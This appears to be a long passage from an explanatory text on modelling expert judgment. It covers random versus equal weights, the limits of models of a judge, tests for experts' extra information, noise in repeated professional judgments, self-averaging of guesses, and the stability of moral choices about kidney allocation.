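Dawes and Corrigan reported only the average accuracy of their random formulas. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) reports the full range of accuracy and adds a comparison that separates the effect of consistency from that of good weights. Yu and Kuncel used records from a consulting firm whose psychologists, all with doctorates, had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies.

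| Sample | Years | Candidates | Assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, financial services | 1994–1997 | 231 | 26 |
| Company B, food retail, first sample | 1980–1988 | 195 | 23 |
| Company B, food retail, second sample | 1989–1999 | 421 | 30 |

The candidates took personality and ability tests, gave interviews, worked through a manager's in-tray and joined group discussions without an appointed leader. The assessors rated each candidate on seven qualities: adjustment, administration, communication, interpersonal skills, judgment, leadership and motivation. They then combined the seven ratings in their heads into an overall rating of the candidate's fit for the job. The criterion was a supervisor's later rating of job performance.

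Yu and Kuncel combined the same seven ratings with random weights between 0 and 0.5, in two simulations that they ran 10,000 times each. In one, they drew a single set of seven weights and used it for every candidate. In the other, they drew a new set for each candidate, so leadership might count heavily for one person and hardly at all for the next. For comparison, they added up the seven ratings with equal weights and fitted a regression to the supervisors' ratings.

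| Correlation with job performance | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate, average | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for all candidates, average | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Same random weights for all candidates, range | 0.10 to 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.29 |
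| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Regression weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share of consistent random formulas that beat the experts | 76.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of inconsistent random formulas that beat the experts | 0% | 8.5% | 22.2% |

At Company B, all 10,000 consistent random formulas predicted performance better than the experts did in both samples. At Company A, the experts did about as well as a typical random formula. The experts may have had information that the formulas lacked, such as résumés and results on individual exercises.

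Some of the published figures are inconsistent. In the first Company B sample, the experts and the inconsistent formulas both have an average correlation of 0.16, so roughly half of those formulas should have beaten the experts, but Yu and Kuncel report 8.5%. Equal weights should also do at least as well as the average random formula, but their correlations at Company B are 0.01 and 0.02 lower. The correlations reported there for experts and equal weights may be slightly too low. Even if they were raised by a few hundredths, the experts' correlation would still be far below that of consistent random weights.

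Yu and Kuncel fitted and scored the regression weights on the same candidates, which makes the weights look better than they should and means no others could have beaten them. A standard correction for fitting seven weights puts the best attainable correlations at about 0.18, 0.36 and 0.27, so equal weights were close to the maximum.

Yu and Kuncel conclude that inconsistency drastically reduces experts' accuracy. In the simulations, the same ratings predict about twice as well when every candidate gets the same weights as when the weights vary from candidate to candidate. But the simulations don't show that inconsistency caused the experts' low accuracy. An assessor who always favoured some irrelevant quality, such as a confident manner, could have a correlation of 0.16 while being perfectly consistent.

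Yu and Kuncel also had to pool the assessors, because each saw only about 8 to 14 candidates on average. If one assessor is strict and another generous, the pooled correlation falls even when both are perfectly consistent. A single formula for everyone reduces such differences, but modelling each assessor separately would not remove them. Yu and Kuncel did not test models of the assessors, so we don't know whether the assessors' weights were better than random ones.

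### What a model's win over its judge proves

A model has to do better than both its judge and a formula with the same cues and signs but arbitrary weights before we can conclude that it has captured the judge's expertise and left out the mistakes. In Dawes's table, the Illinois students' models gained 0.17 over the students, but random weights gained 0.18 and unit weights 0.27. The students' weights added nothing to what the analyst could have learned by asking which way each cue counts.

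In Dawes and Corrigan's summary, success depends on picking the right variables and then adding them up. People still supply the variables. In Yu and Kuncel's data, for example, psychologists produced all seven ratings that the random formulas combined. The officer's choice and scoring of the cues may likewise matter more than the weights she gives them.

In Dawes's simplest example, which used neither an expert's weights nor a regression, he and John Howard predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Of 42 couples studied in Missouri, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy couples did. In a later group of 27 people at Oregon, the difference correlated 0.40 with their ratings of their own happiness, although neither frequency alone reliably predicted happiness.

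A study of sentencing weakly supports the same conclusion. Armstrong describes a model that Simester and Brodie built in 1993 from how 38 court judges in New Zealand sentenced sex offenders. It was about as accurate as a formula that gave equal weight to each feature the judges used. But they examined 23 features with only 67 offenders, and tested the model on 22 offenders. With so few cases per feature, even a judge's sensible weights would be hard to recover.

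A close fit to the judge's ratings doesn't prove much about the weights either. Dawes called linear models "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit data too easily. Suppose one officer weights grades, test scores and letters 3, 2 and 1, while another reverses those weights. If the cues correlate 0.3 with one another, the two officers' scores still correlate 0.86. An analyst who mistook one officer's weights for the other's could therefore still reproduce either officer's ratings fairly well.

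### When the cues conflict

The case for equal weights depends on cues that mostly agree, or at least don't conflict. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argued that we can't assume this when someone has to choose among options. The difficult choices are between applicants who are each better in some respect. A committee doesn't need a formula to prefer an applicant with a test score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 to one with 400 and 2.5.

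McClelland therefore set aside any option that another option equals or beats on every attribute. Among the remaining options, a higher score on one attribute means a lower score on another, so the attributes correlate negatively even if they correlate positively in the full set. In one of his examples, the remaining options lie along a quarter-circle and two attributes correlate −0.93. If a person's true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, scores based on equal weights account for about 12% of the variance in that person's evaluations.

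The resulting choice loses less value than you would expect from that figure. On the quarter-circle, this person's best option has a value of 0.79, and choosing with equal weights gives 0.71, or 90% as much. Reversing the weights loses 40%. McClelland calculates that equal weights can lose almost half the available value when the trade-off is steeper.

He also re-examined a case that Dawes had used to promote equal weights. In 1974 the Denver police wanted bullets that were more likely to stop an attacker, but opponents said the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Policymakers couldn't agree on how much each consideration mattered. Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets, then weighted the considerations equally. The City Council accepted the result, a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use.

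Of the 80 bullets that the experts rated, McClelland found that only three could come out on top under any weights. The best one depends on the weight given to stopping power, with the rest going to avoiding injury:

| Weight on stopping power | Best bullet |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Least stopping power, least injury |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | In between |
| Above 0.54 | Most stopping power, most injury |

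Equal weights lead to the middle bullet, but a weight of 0.55 would have changed the choice. For someone whose true weight on stopping power is 0.7, the middle bullet has only 65% of the value of the best one. Equal weights worked in Denver as a compromise between people who disagreed, not as an estimate of what any of them valued.

McClelland accepted the mathematics behind equal weights for prediction, and his objection does little to undermine the results in Dawes's table, because those researchers wanted to predict outcomes for everyone in a group, including people who were strong or weak on every cue. But a formula that ranks a whole pool of applicants adequately can still be unreliable for filling the last few places. Suppose one applicant is one standard deviation above average on grades and one below on letters, another is the reverse, and both have average test scores. Unit weights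 give them the same total, so the choice between them depends entirely on whether the school values grades or letters more.

Weights matter even more when the criterion is what someone values, because there may be no outcome that equal weights could predict well by accident. This could be true of judgments used to train AI systems, if people have to trade one value against another. If a model of the judge recovers the judge's priorities, it can add information that equal weights can't.

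A model may not need to recover a judge's weights precisely. On McClelland's quarter-circle, if the true weight on one attribute is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 preserves at least 95% of the value. An automobile club weighted 11 features to compare 24 cars. Equal weights picked a car worth 59 points by the club's own standard, while the best car was worth 68. Weighting the features by their rank, from 11 for the most important to 1 for the least, picked the same car as the club's original weights.

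An analyst who wants to learn an officer's priorities should therefore give her files that are strong on some cues and weak on others. The scores of the two officers with opposite priorities correlated 0.86 when the cues correlated 0.3. On files in which the cues correlate −0.3, their scores would correlate only 0.30, and the analyst could tell the officers apart with far fewer ratings.

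## What a model of a judge leaves out and what it copies

Even a model that recovers the officer's priorities exactly can use only the cues in its formula. In Meehl's broken-leg example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. An actuarial table gives him a 90% chance of going this Friday, but a clinician who knows that he has just broken his leg will put it close to zero. If she made all her earlier predictions when Glotz could walk, a model fitted to them would have no weight for a broken leg and would give the same answer as the table.

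The analyst could add broken legs to the list of cues, but would have to anticipate them and every other rare reason for staying at home. Also, if a cue appears in only one of 500 cases, its weight is estimated from a single judgment and includes all the noise in that judgment.

Armstrong gives the example of a racehorse with a broken leg, which is obvious to anyone who sees the horse but doesn't affect the prediction of a model without a cue for health. He suggests using the model until something important changes that it doesn't cover, and then overriding or rebuilding it. He adds that no researcher had found the problem to be serious. This is only mildly reassuring, because the judges in many of the studies saw only the coded cues and couldn't have noticed anything like a broken leg.

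### What ends up in the residual

Broken legs are rare, but an interaction between cues can affect many cases. Two cues interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, poor grades may count for less when a letter explains them. The effect of a single cue can also change direction. In Armstrong's example, a department hiring new PhDs dislikes a candidate having no publications, likes a few, and is suspicious of a large number. A weighted sum can't represent that pattern using the publication count alone, but the analyst can replace the count with two yes-or-no cues, one for having any publications and one for having more than six.

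The gain from such refinements is usually small. In the 136 studies behind Grove and Meehl's review, formulas that included interactions had a larger advantage over clinicians than formulas that didn't, but almost all of the difference came from one study by Goldberg. Without that study, the difference was about two percentage points in the hit rate. This suggests that interactions added little to prediction in those tasks, though the experts may still have used them.

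Recoding can't supply information that nobody recorded. A physician can examine a patient whose file contains only test results. A child-abuse hotline worker hears the caller, while the county's database holds only the family's history with public agencies.

All of this ends up in the residual, along with the judge's slips. Suppose the model gives an applicant 74 and the officer gives 60. She may have noticed a hint of plagiarism in a letter, or she may have misread a grade average of 3.8 as 3.3. The residual is −14 in both cases. A second rating might expose the misreading, but not a lasting prejudice against graduates of some college. The student's result can't show whether she was right either, since a good applicant can fall ill and do badly. Valid exceptions can be distinguished from slips only over many cases, where the valid ones tend to agree with the outcomes.

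### Testing whether departures are informative

The simplest test compares applicants who get the same score from the model. If those the officer rated above that score later do better than those she rated below it, her departures from the model contain some valid information. The test doesn't show whether she is using the recorded cues nonlinearly or knows something that isn't in the data.

A more general test comes from Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They start with two patients whose chest X-rays are identical. If a physician can say which of them has a collapsed lung, and is right more often than chance over many such pairs, she must know something that the X-rays don't show. Real X-rays are hardly ever identical, so they look instead for groups of patients whom no model in a chosen class can usefully tell apart. A group qualifies if, for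 every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

Here X is the recorded data, Y is the outcome, α is a small number, and Cov is covariance, which is correlation before adjusting for scale. Within such a group, every model's predictions are almost unrelated to the outcome. The analyst divides all the cases into such groups and checks whether the expert's judgments, Ŷ, are related to the outcome inside each one.

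If they are, the analyst can improve on every model in the class by fitting a straight line inside each group that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment alone. Alur and colleagues prove that, for judgments and outcomes between 0 and 1,

squared error of the line ≤ squared error of any model in the class − 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² + 2α

Fitting the line reduces the squared error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of the expert's judgments. Judgments between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance. When the expert's judgments are unrelated to the outcome, the line is flat and the prediction doesn't depend on them.

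The meaning of a positive result depends on the class of models. If the class contains only weighted sums, the expert may be using an interaction between recorded variables. If it contains every practical way of using the recorded data, she probably has information from outside the record.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition in reading chest X-rays. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 X-rays. Three radiologists read the same images and did about as well overall as the algorithms. But for 148 of the patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms said that the patient had the condition, so none of them could tell these patients apart.

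The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not.

| | Correct among the 106 with the condition | Correct among the 42 without it | Total correct out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight algorithms | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists did better than every algorithm in this group on a correlation measure that scores zero when everyone is given the same answer. In the number of correct answers, two radiologists were ahead by one patient and the third was behind by nine. Radiologist 1 correctly cleared 18 people but missed 17 who had the condition, so using their answers outright would be an improvement only if a false alarm were at least about as bad as a missed case.

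The radiologists' answers were still informative. Of the patients radiologist 1 called positive, 79% had the condition, compared with 49% of those called negative. Predicting 79% and 49% for these two groups gives an average squared error of 0.187, while predicting the overall rate of 72% for everyone gives 0.203.

These three radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had found something in the images that the eight algorithms missed, and a better algorithm might find it too. The criterion was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so a mistake that radiologists generally share would count as correct. This may make the three look better than they were.

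In a second experiment, which used a wider class of models, people looked at photographs of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. A model built from 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. But people's guesses still predicted success among photographs that the model scored similarly, so people can add information to a model that is more accurate than they are.

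### Overriding, averaging and rating the cues

An obvious way to use the expert's extra information is to let her override the model. Meehl, as Recht notes, would first check her record on such claims, and the example of Professor Glotz shows how good that record has to be. Suppose she changes the prediction from 90% to zero whenever she believes Glotz can't go. If she is right, the squared error falls from 0.81 to 0. If she is wrong and it is an ordinary Friday, the expected squared error rises by the same amount, from 0.09 to 0.90. Her overrides therefore help only if more than half of the broken legs she reports are real.

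A less reliable clinician can still be useful if her report only partly overrides the model's prediction. If 30% of the broken legs she reports are real, Glotz goes to the cinema on 63% of the Fridays when she reports one. The expected squared error on those Fridays is 0.31 if we ignore her, 0.63 if we fully accept her report, and 0.23 if we predict 63%.

The evidence mostly suggests that people do not improve a model's predictions by overriding them. College counsellors who knew an equation's prediction tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, and people who adjusted a temperature curve to forecast another American city would have been more accurate if they had copied it unchanged. In the X-ray study, having a radiologist judge the 148 patients would have left the number of errors about the same or raised it.

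A milder remedy is to average the expert's prediction with the model's. If one is 10 points too high and the other is 6 points too low, the average is only 2 points too high. Grove and Meehl scorn people who claim to use both methods, because a committee can't admit and reject the same applicant. They are right about the final decision, but a committee can average the two forecasts before making it.

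Blattberg and Hoch (1990) combined managers' forecasts with those of statistical models in five business forecasting tasks. The combined forecasts were more accurate than either alone in all five tasks, and explained on average 9 percentage points more of the variance than the better of the two. They suggested giving manager and model equal weight as a rule of thumb.

Their models were fitted to outcomes, so a manager and a model could make quite different mistakes. A model of the officer copies her policy, so averaging her ratings with the model's can't remove an error in that policy. The average equals the model's rating plus half the residual, so it keeps half of each insight or slip that the model leaves out. The lens model equation shows when averaging helps.

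| Values used for the terms of the equation | Judge | Model of the judge | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example, with little valid information in the residuals (C = 0.05) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth's averages for experts (C = 0.17) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

For a typical expert, the average of the expert's and the model's predictions is slightly more accurate than either alone. For a judge whose departures from the model are mostly noise, averaging loses part of the accuracy gained by using the model. Either way, the officer still has to rate every file, so the model no longer saves any work.

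Experts can also rate the cues and let a formula combine the ratings, as in Einhorn's study of biopsies and Wittman's scale for predicting the outcome of electroshock therapy. Grove and Meehl's figures imply that Wittman's scale was correct for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. The scale did better in all five categories of outcome, though only by 46% to 34% for patients who improved slightly.

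Subjective ratings add noise to the formula. Armstrong cites Hamm's 1991 study of highway engineers, in which models using objective measures were more accurate than models using subjective ones. Expert ratings are therefore most useful for things that nobody can measure directly.

Ratings can also turn exceptions into cues. Grove and Meehl suggest looking at past cases in which the clinician did better than the formula, asking what information the clinician used, and adding it to the formula. They also propose recording the facts that staff cite in case conferences when arguing for or against a decision. If the officer often departs from her model because of something in the letters, a reader can score every letter for it. This works for exceptions that recur, but someone still has to notice a truly unusual case.

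### Errors that the model copies

The part of a judgment that the model copies can also be wrong. In a 1984 study by Werner and colleagues, which Armstrong describes, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 mental patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated 0.49 with patients' suspiciousness, but suspiciousness correlated −0.03 with actual assaults. A model fitted to outcomes linked assaults in the seven days after admission to previous assaults and ratings of hostility.

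With only 40 patients, the true correlation between suspiciousness and assaults could be anywhere from about −0.34 to 0.28, so the study doesn't rule out a link, but it suggests that the psychiatrists greatly overestimated it. The 0.49 correlation between suspiciousness and their judgments may also exaggerate how much they relied on suspiciousness, since suspicious patients may also have seemed hostile. Either way, a model of the psychiatrists would reproduce the overestimate, and their judgments alone wouldn't reveal it. The researchers could detect it because they had a record of assaults.

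Removing noise from a mistaken policy still reduces the squared error, but it can increase the harm when a cutoff turns scores into decisions. Suppose a psychiatrist sends patients to a secure ward if their risk score is above 50. Without noise, her policy would give ten harmless but suspicious patients a score of 55 and ten harmless patients who are not suspicious a score of 45. If her noise has a standard deviation of 10, she will send about seven of the first ten to the secure ward and three of the others. A model of her policy will send all ten suspicious patients and none of the others. Both make about ten mistakes, but all of the model's mistakes affect suspicious patients. If all the harmless patients were suspicious, the model would also make more mistakes than she does.

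A second opinion no longer protects these patients if every hospital uses the same model. Alur and colleagues describe a similar problem, "algorithmic monoculture", in which different algorithms make the same mistakes, perhaps because developers trained them on similar data.

Consistency can also prevent the hospital from collecting the evidence that would reveal the error. An inconsistent psychiatrist leaves some suspicious patients on an open ward, where staff can see that they don't attack anyone. If the model sends all of them to a secure ward, the hospital may never learn that they would have been safe on an open one. Statistical corrections for missing outcomes can't solve this problem, because they require every kind of case to have some chance of producing a recorded outcome.

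### Flexible models and agreement among experts

Machine-learning methods can fit much more complicated policies than a weighted sum can. With enough judgments, they could recover the officer's rule about letters that explain poor grades without an analyst thinking of it, but they can't recover what she learned from an unrecorded phone call. They would also copy more of her consistent mistakes. For example, a flexible model could copy her habit of marking down applicants with one particular combination of college and degree subject, which a weighted sum might miss.

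In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) modeled the workers at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which calls to investigate. They used 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, with more than 800 variables describing the families, and built models with both neural networks and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The two kinds of model did about equally well at picking out calls that led to various later outcomes. The neural networks' flexibility brought little benefit even with this much data, perhaps because the information the simple model missed was in the calls themselves.

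De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly wanted to combine the workers' decisions with outcomes. The county already used a model that predicted whether a child would be removed from home. Removal is only one sign of danger, since many children at risk can stay with their families if they get help. The workers' decisions reflect a broader idea of risk, but they also contain noise and personal bias. The researchers therefore learn from the workers only when the workers seem to agree.

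Only one worker handled each call, so the method infers whether other workers would have agreed. It first trains a model to predict the workers' decisions and selects the calls for which the model gives one decision a probability above 95%. A high probability might still reflect the habits of one person who takes all the calls of a certain kind, such as those on a night shift, so the method then estimates how much each prediction would change if any one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. A selected call stays if no worker has appreciable influence over its prediction. Otherwise, the method drops it from the selection if a few workers have most of the influence or if too much of the influence is in the opposite direction. For the calls that remain selected, the workers' decision replaces the recorded outcome. A final model then learns from these decisions and from the recorded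 outcomes of the other calls.

They tested the final model on two outcomes it had not seen in training: whether an investigator substantiated the report and whether the family was offered services. It identified these cases considerably better than the model trained only on removals, and it predicted removals about as well. This supports the idea that the workers recognized real risks that were absent from the removal records. But investigators and hotline workers belong to the same child-welfare system and may share some mistaken beliefs. The outcomes were also available only for calls that a worker had chosen to investigate.

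Simulations allowed a stricter test, because the researchers could decide which patients truly needed priority. They took vital signs from real emergency-room patients and simulated 20 triage experts with various faults. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Simulated experts | Model trained on outcomes | Model of the experts | Model trained on the mixture |
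|---|---|---|---|
| All wrongly turn away 72% of one group of younger patients, but judge others accurately | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Half turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

In the first three rows, the method learned something useful from the experts, even though a model of them did worse than the model trained on outcomes. The experts' errors were too irregular to pass the 95% threshold. In the last row, their prejudice was perfectly consistent, so the method treated it as knowledge. The same error could have occurred with the corn judges, who agreed with one another about traits that had little to do with yield.

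De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that a large change in how often the model selects one group compared with another is a warning sign of this. In the last simulation, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, against 10 to 21 in the other simulations of bias against women. They accept that such a shift isn't proof, because a model that corrected an older injustice would also produce one. The hotline data showed little change. Among the highest-scoring quarter of calls, 50% involved a Black child under the final model, compared with 49% under the model trained on removals and 52% under the model of the workers. This comparison would not reveal a bias that affected both the workers' decisions and the removals.

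The method does not solve the broken-leg problem. If a worker's decision depended on something the caller said, a model can't predict it from the recorded variables with 95% confidence, and the method falls back on the recorded outcome. The method also needs data from several experts, because a confident prediction of a single officer's next decision shows only that she tends to be consistent.

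## How much one person's repeated judgments vary

The most direct way to measure an officer's consistency, which requires no model, is to give her the same file twice and compare her answers. If she remembers her first answer, she may repeat it and look more consistent than she is. Armstrong thinks a week between the two ratings is probably enough for a moderately complex task. He describes a 1979 study by Einhorn and two colleagues in which an expert judged the nutritional quality of cereal in 20 cases, three times each.

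When the answers are numbers, the noise variance is half the average squared difference between the two ratings, because both ratings contribute noise to the difference. If the officer's two ratings of four files differ by 6, −2, 4 and −4 points, the squares average 18, so her noise has a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 points. This assumes that her policy stayed the same. If she had become stricter between the two ratings, the calculation would count the change as noise.

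### Differences within and between people

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" more broadly, to mean any unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, including disagreement between judges. Level noise arises because some judges are more generous than others on average. Stable pattern noise arises because judges respond differently to particular cases, for instance when research experience impresses one officer but not another. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's answers from one time to the next.

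Suppose two officers each rate two applicants twice:

| | First rating | Second rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A, applicant 1 | 80 | 84 | 82 |
| Officer A, applicant 2 | 64 | 68 | 66 |
| Officer B, applicant 1 | 66 | 70 | 68 |
| Officer B, applicant 2 | 62 | 66 | 64 |

Officer A's ratings are 8 points higher on average, which is level noise. But the gap is 14 points for applicant 1 and only 2 points for applicant 2, which is pattern noise. Each officer's ratings of the same file also differ by 4 points, which is occasion noise. The variance of the ratings around each applicant's average is 29, of which level noise contributes 16, pattern noise 9 and occasion noise 4.

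Only the last 4 is noise in the narrower sense, and it is the only part that modelling each officer separately would remove.

### Repeated judgments in several professions

Several studies besides Libby's repeat test of loan officers on ten companies have measured occasion noise in professional work. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners, each on 25 pairs of prints they had compared about seven months earlier. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course in which pathologists scored the same 15 samples on two days, estimating how many of a tumour's cells carried PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a paper on a new imaging technique, cites earlier research in which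 pathologists reread breast biopsies they had diagnosed six months before.

| Judges | Judgment | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | Whether a company would fail | 89% |
| Fingerprint examiners | The prints match | 89.1% |
| Fingerprint examiners | The prints don't match | 90.1% |
| Pathologists, lung tumours | Whether at least 1% of cells carry PD-L1 | 95.9% |
| Pathologists, lung tumours | Whether at least 50% of cells carry PD-L1 | 91.4% |
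| Pathologists, breast biopsies | Invasive cancer | 92% |
| Pathologists, breast biopsies | Cancer confined to the milk ducts | 84% |
| Pathologists, breast biopsies | Abnormal cells that are not cancer | 53% |

If a loan officer answers the same yes-or-no questions twice and his answers agree 89% of the time, his chance of departing from his usual answer on any one occasion is only about 6%, assuming that chance is the same each time. The 11% disagreement rate is nearly twice as high because the answers differ whenever he departs on one occasion but not the other.

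Raw agreement also depends on how common each answer is. About 80% of the lung samples were positive at the 1% cutoff, so pathologists who answered at random in those proportions would agree with themselves 68% of the time. At the 50% cutoff, random answers would agree 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. It is 0.87 at the 1% cutoff and 0.83 at the 50% cutoff, so the pathologists were about equally consistent at both.

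The lowest figure in the table is for a diagnosis between healthy tissue and cancer, where a small change of opinion in either direction changes the diagnosis. A pathologist who sees an obvious invasive cancer would have to change her mind a great deal to diagnose something else. The fingerprint examiners' changes were also mostly small, since most of their changed decisions became "inconclusive" and relatively few were reversals.

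These studies differ in the time between judgments and the number of possible answers, so their figures can't be used to rank the professions by consistency. Ashton (2000) reviewed research on repeated professional judgments and found that average reliability varied by field. It also differed depending on whether the repeats were designed to test internal consistency or stability over time. He called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

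### Averaging a person with themselves

If some of the difference between one person's two answers is noise, their average should be more accurate than either one. Vul and Pashler tested this in 2008 by asking people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asking for a second, different guess at each. The average of the two guesses was more accurate overall than a single guess. Another group made their second guesses three weeks later, and averaging helped them more. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment under a plan registered in advance. In a McGraw Hill teaching exercise based on the replication, the average has a smaller mean squared error than either guess.

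The delay probably helped because people had forgotten their first guesses, which made the errors in the two guesses less alike. Suppose each answer's error has a variance of σ² and the two errors have a correlation of ρ. Then:

error variance of the average = (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two of a person's answers halves the error variance if the errors are uncorrelated, but doesn't reduce it if the errors are identical. The average of k answers has error variance σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k, where σ² is the error variance of a single answer and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two answers. This approaches ρσ² as k grows.

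| Correlation between errors | Error variance left with 2 answers | With 10 answers | With unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 37% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 73% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% | 90% |

One person's errors on the same question correlate because her bias is the same each time she answers it. If an officer has an average squared bias of 25 and a noise variance of 10, and her biases on different files average out to zero, the errors in two ratings of the same file correlate at 25/35, or about 0.71. Averaging two ratings lowers her mean squared error from 35 to 30, and averaging ten lowers it to 26, just above the limit of 25 set by her bias.

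A second answer helps more only if its bias differs from the first's. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) proposed having people argue against themselves to produce such an answer. They called this dialectical bootstrapping, although it doesn't involve fitting a model. They asked 101 students in Basel to estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half of the students then saw their first answers again and were told to assume that each was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and give another date. The other half answered again without seeing their first answers.

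The second answer can be quite poor and still help if it falls on the other side of the truth. If an event happened in 1800 and someone first says 1830, averaging the two answers improves on 1830 as long as the second is between 1710 and 1830.

| Source of the second answer | Average reduction in error | Effect size (d) | Answers on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, simply asked again | 0.3% | 0.12 | 7.9% |
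| Same person, arguing against the first answer | 4.1% | 0.53 | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1% | 0.86 | 17.6% |

The effect size is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains across participants. By this measure, arguing against yourself helped about half as much as asking someone else. Of the participants who argued against themselves, 72% became more accurate and 24% became less accurate.

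White and Antonakis reanalysed Herzog and Hertwig's data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found no advantage from arguing against oneself. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the change in error on each question and taken each person's median. People who simply answered again gave the same date 20% of the time, which makes a median of zero likely. For example, someone who improves on 45% of the questions, does worse on 35% and repeats their answer on 20% has a median change of zero, even though they improve more often than they do worse. The median was zero for 29 of the 51 people who simply answered again, but for only two of the 50 who argued against themselves.

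White and Antonakis instead compared each person's median error before and after averaging. It fell from 130.9 to 125.8 years for those who argued against their first answers and from 130.5 to 125.4 years for those who didn't, with effect sizes of 0.38 and 0.39. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, conceded that the advantage depends on the measure of accuracy. They defended their own measure by arguing that the method's purpose is to stop people from repeating themselves.

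White and Antonakis's measure is more useful for deciding whether to adopt the technique, because it shows how far off a person typically is with and without it. By that measure, both groups reduced their error by about 4%. Averaging two equally accurate answers with unrelated errors would reduce the root-mean-square error by 29%, so most of each person's error must have been the same both times. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes continuing disagreement about how to measure the benefit of averaging one person's answers and how robust that benefit is.

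### Deciding who gets a kidney

Moral judgments, unlike historical dates, can't be checked against a record to see whether averaging improved them. Researchers can still measure how often people contradict themselves. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people recruited online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make these pairs harder to recognize. Many participants dropped out, and the results cover only the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least half of the requested answers.

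In one of the harder pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years for a kidney, had an elderly dependent, and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years of life, had waited three years, had no elderly dependent, was obese, and would be able to work more hours than patient A. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a participant's answers that matched the patient they chose more often, so the lowest possible value is 50%.

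| Repeated pairs | Average stability, first study | Average stability, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Three meant to be easy | 99.0% to 99.5% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Three meant to be hard | 89.7% to 95.3% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered all six pairs consistently. The figures for the hard pairs aren't directly comparable to the loan officers' 89%, because they measure how often people gave their usual answer, not how often two of their answers matched. Someone who chooses patient A 86% of the time would give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only about 76% of the time. The average agreement was higher, about 80%, because some participants never changed their answers while others changed them often. The participants were therefore less consistent on hard moral choices than the loan officers were on bankruptcies, though the loan officers'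 ten companies presumably included some easy cases.

For the pair described above, participants chose patient A in 53% of all answers. If we code the choices as 1 and 0, their total variance is 0.25, and occasion noise, meaning people's inconsistency with themselves, accounts for about 0.10 of it. That is roughly 40% of the variation, and the other 60% came from stable disagreement between participants.

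Boerstler and colleagues cite similar figures for a different kind of moral choice. In a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

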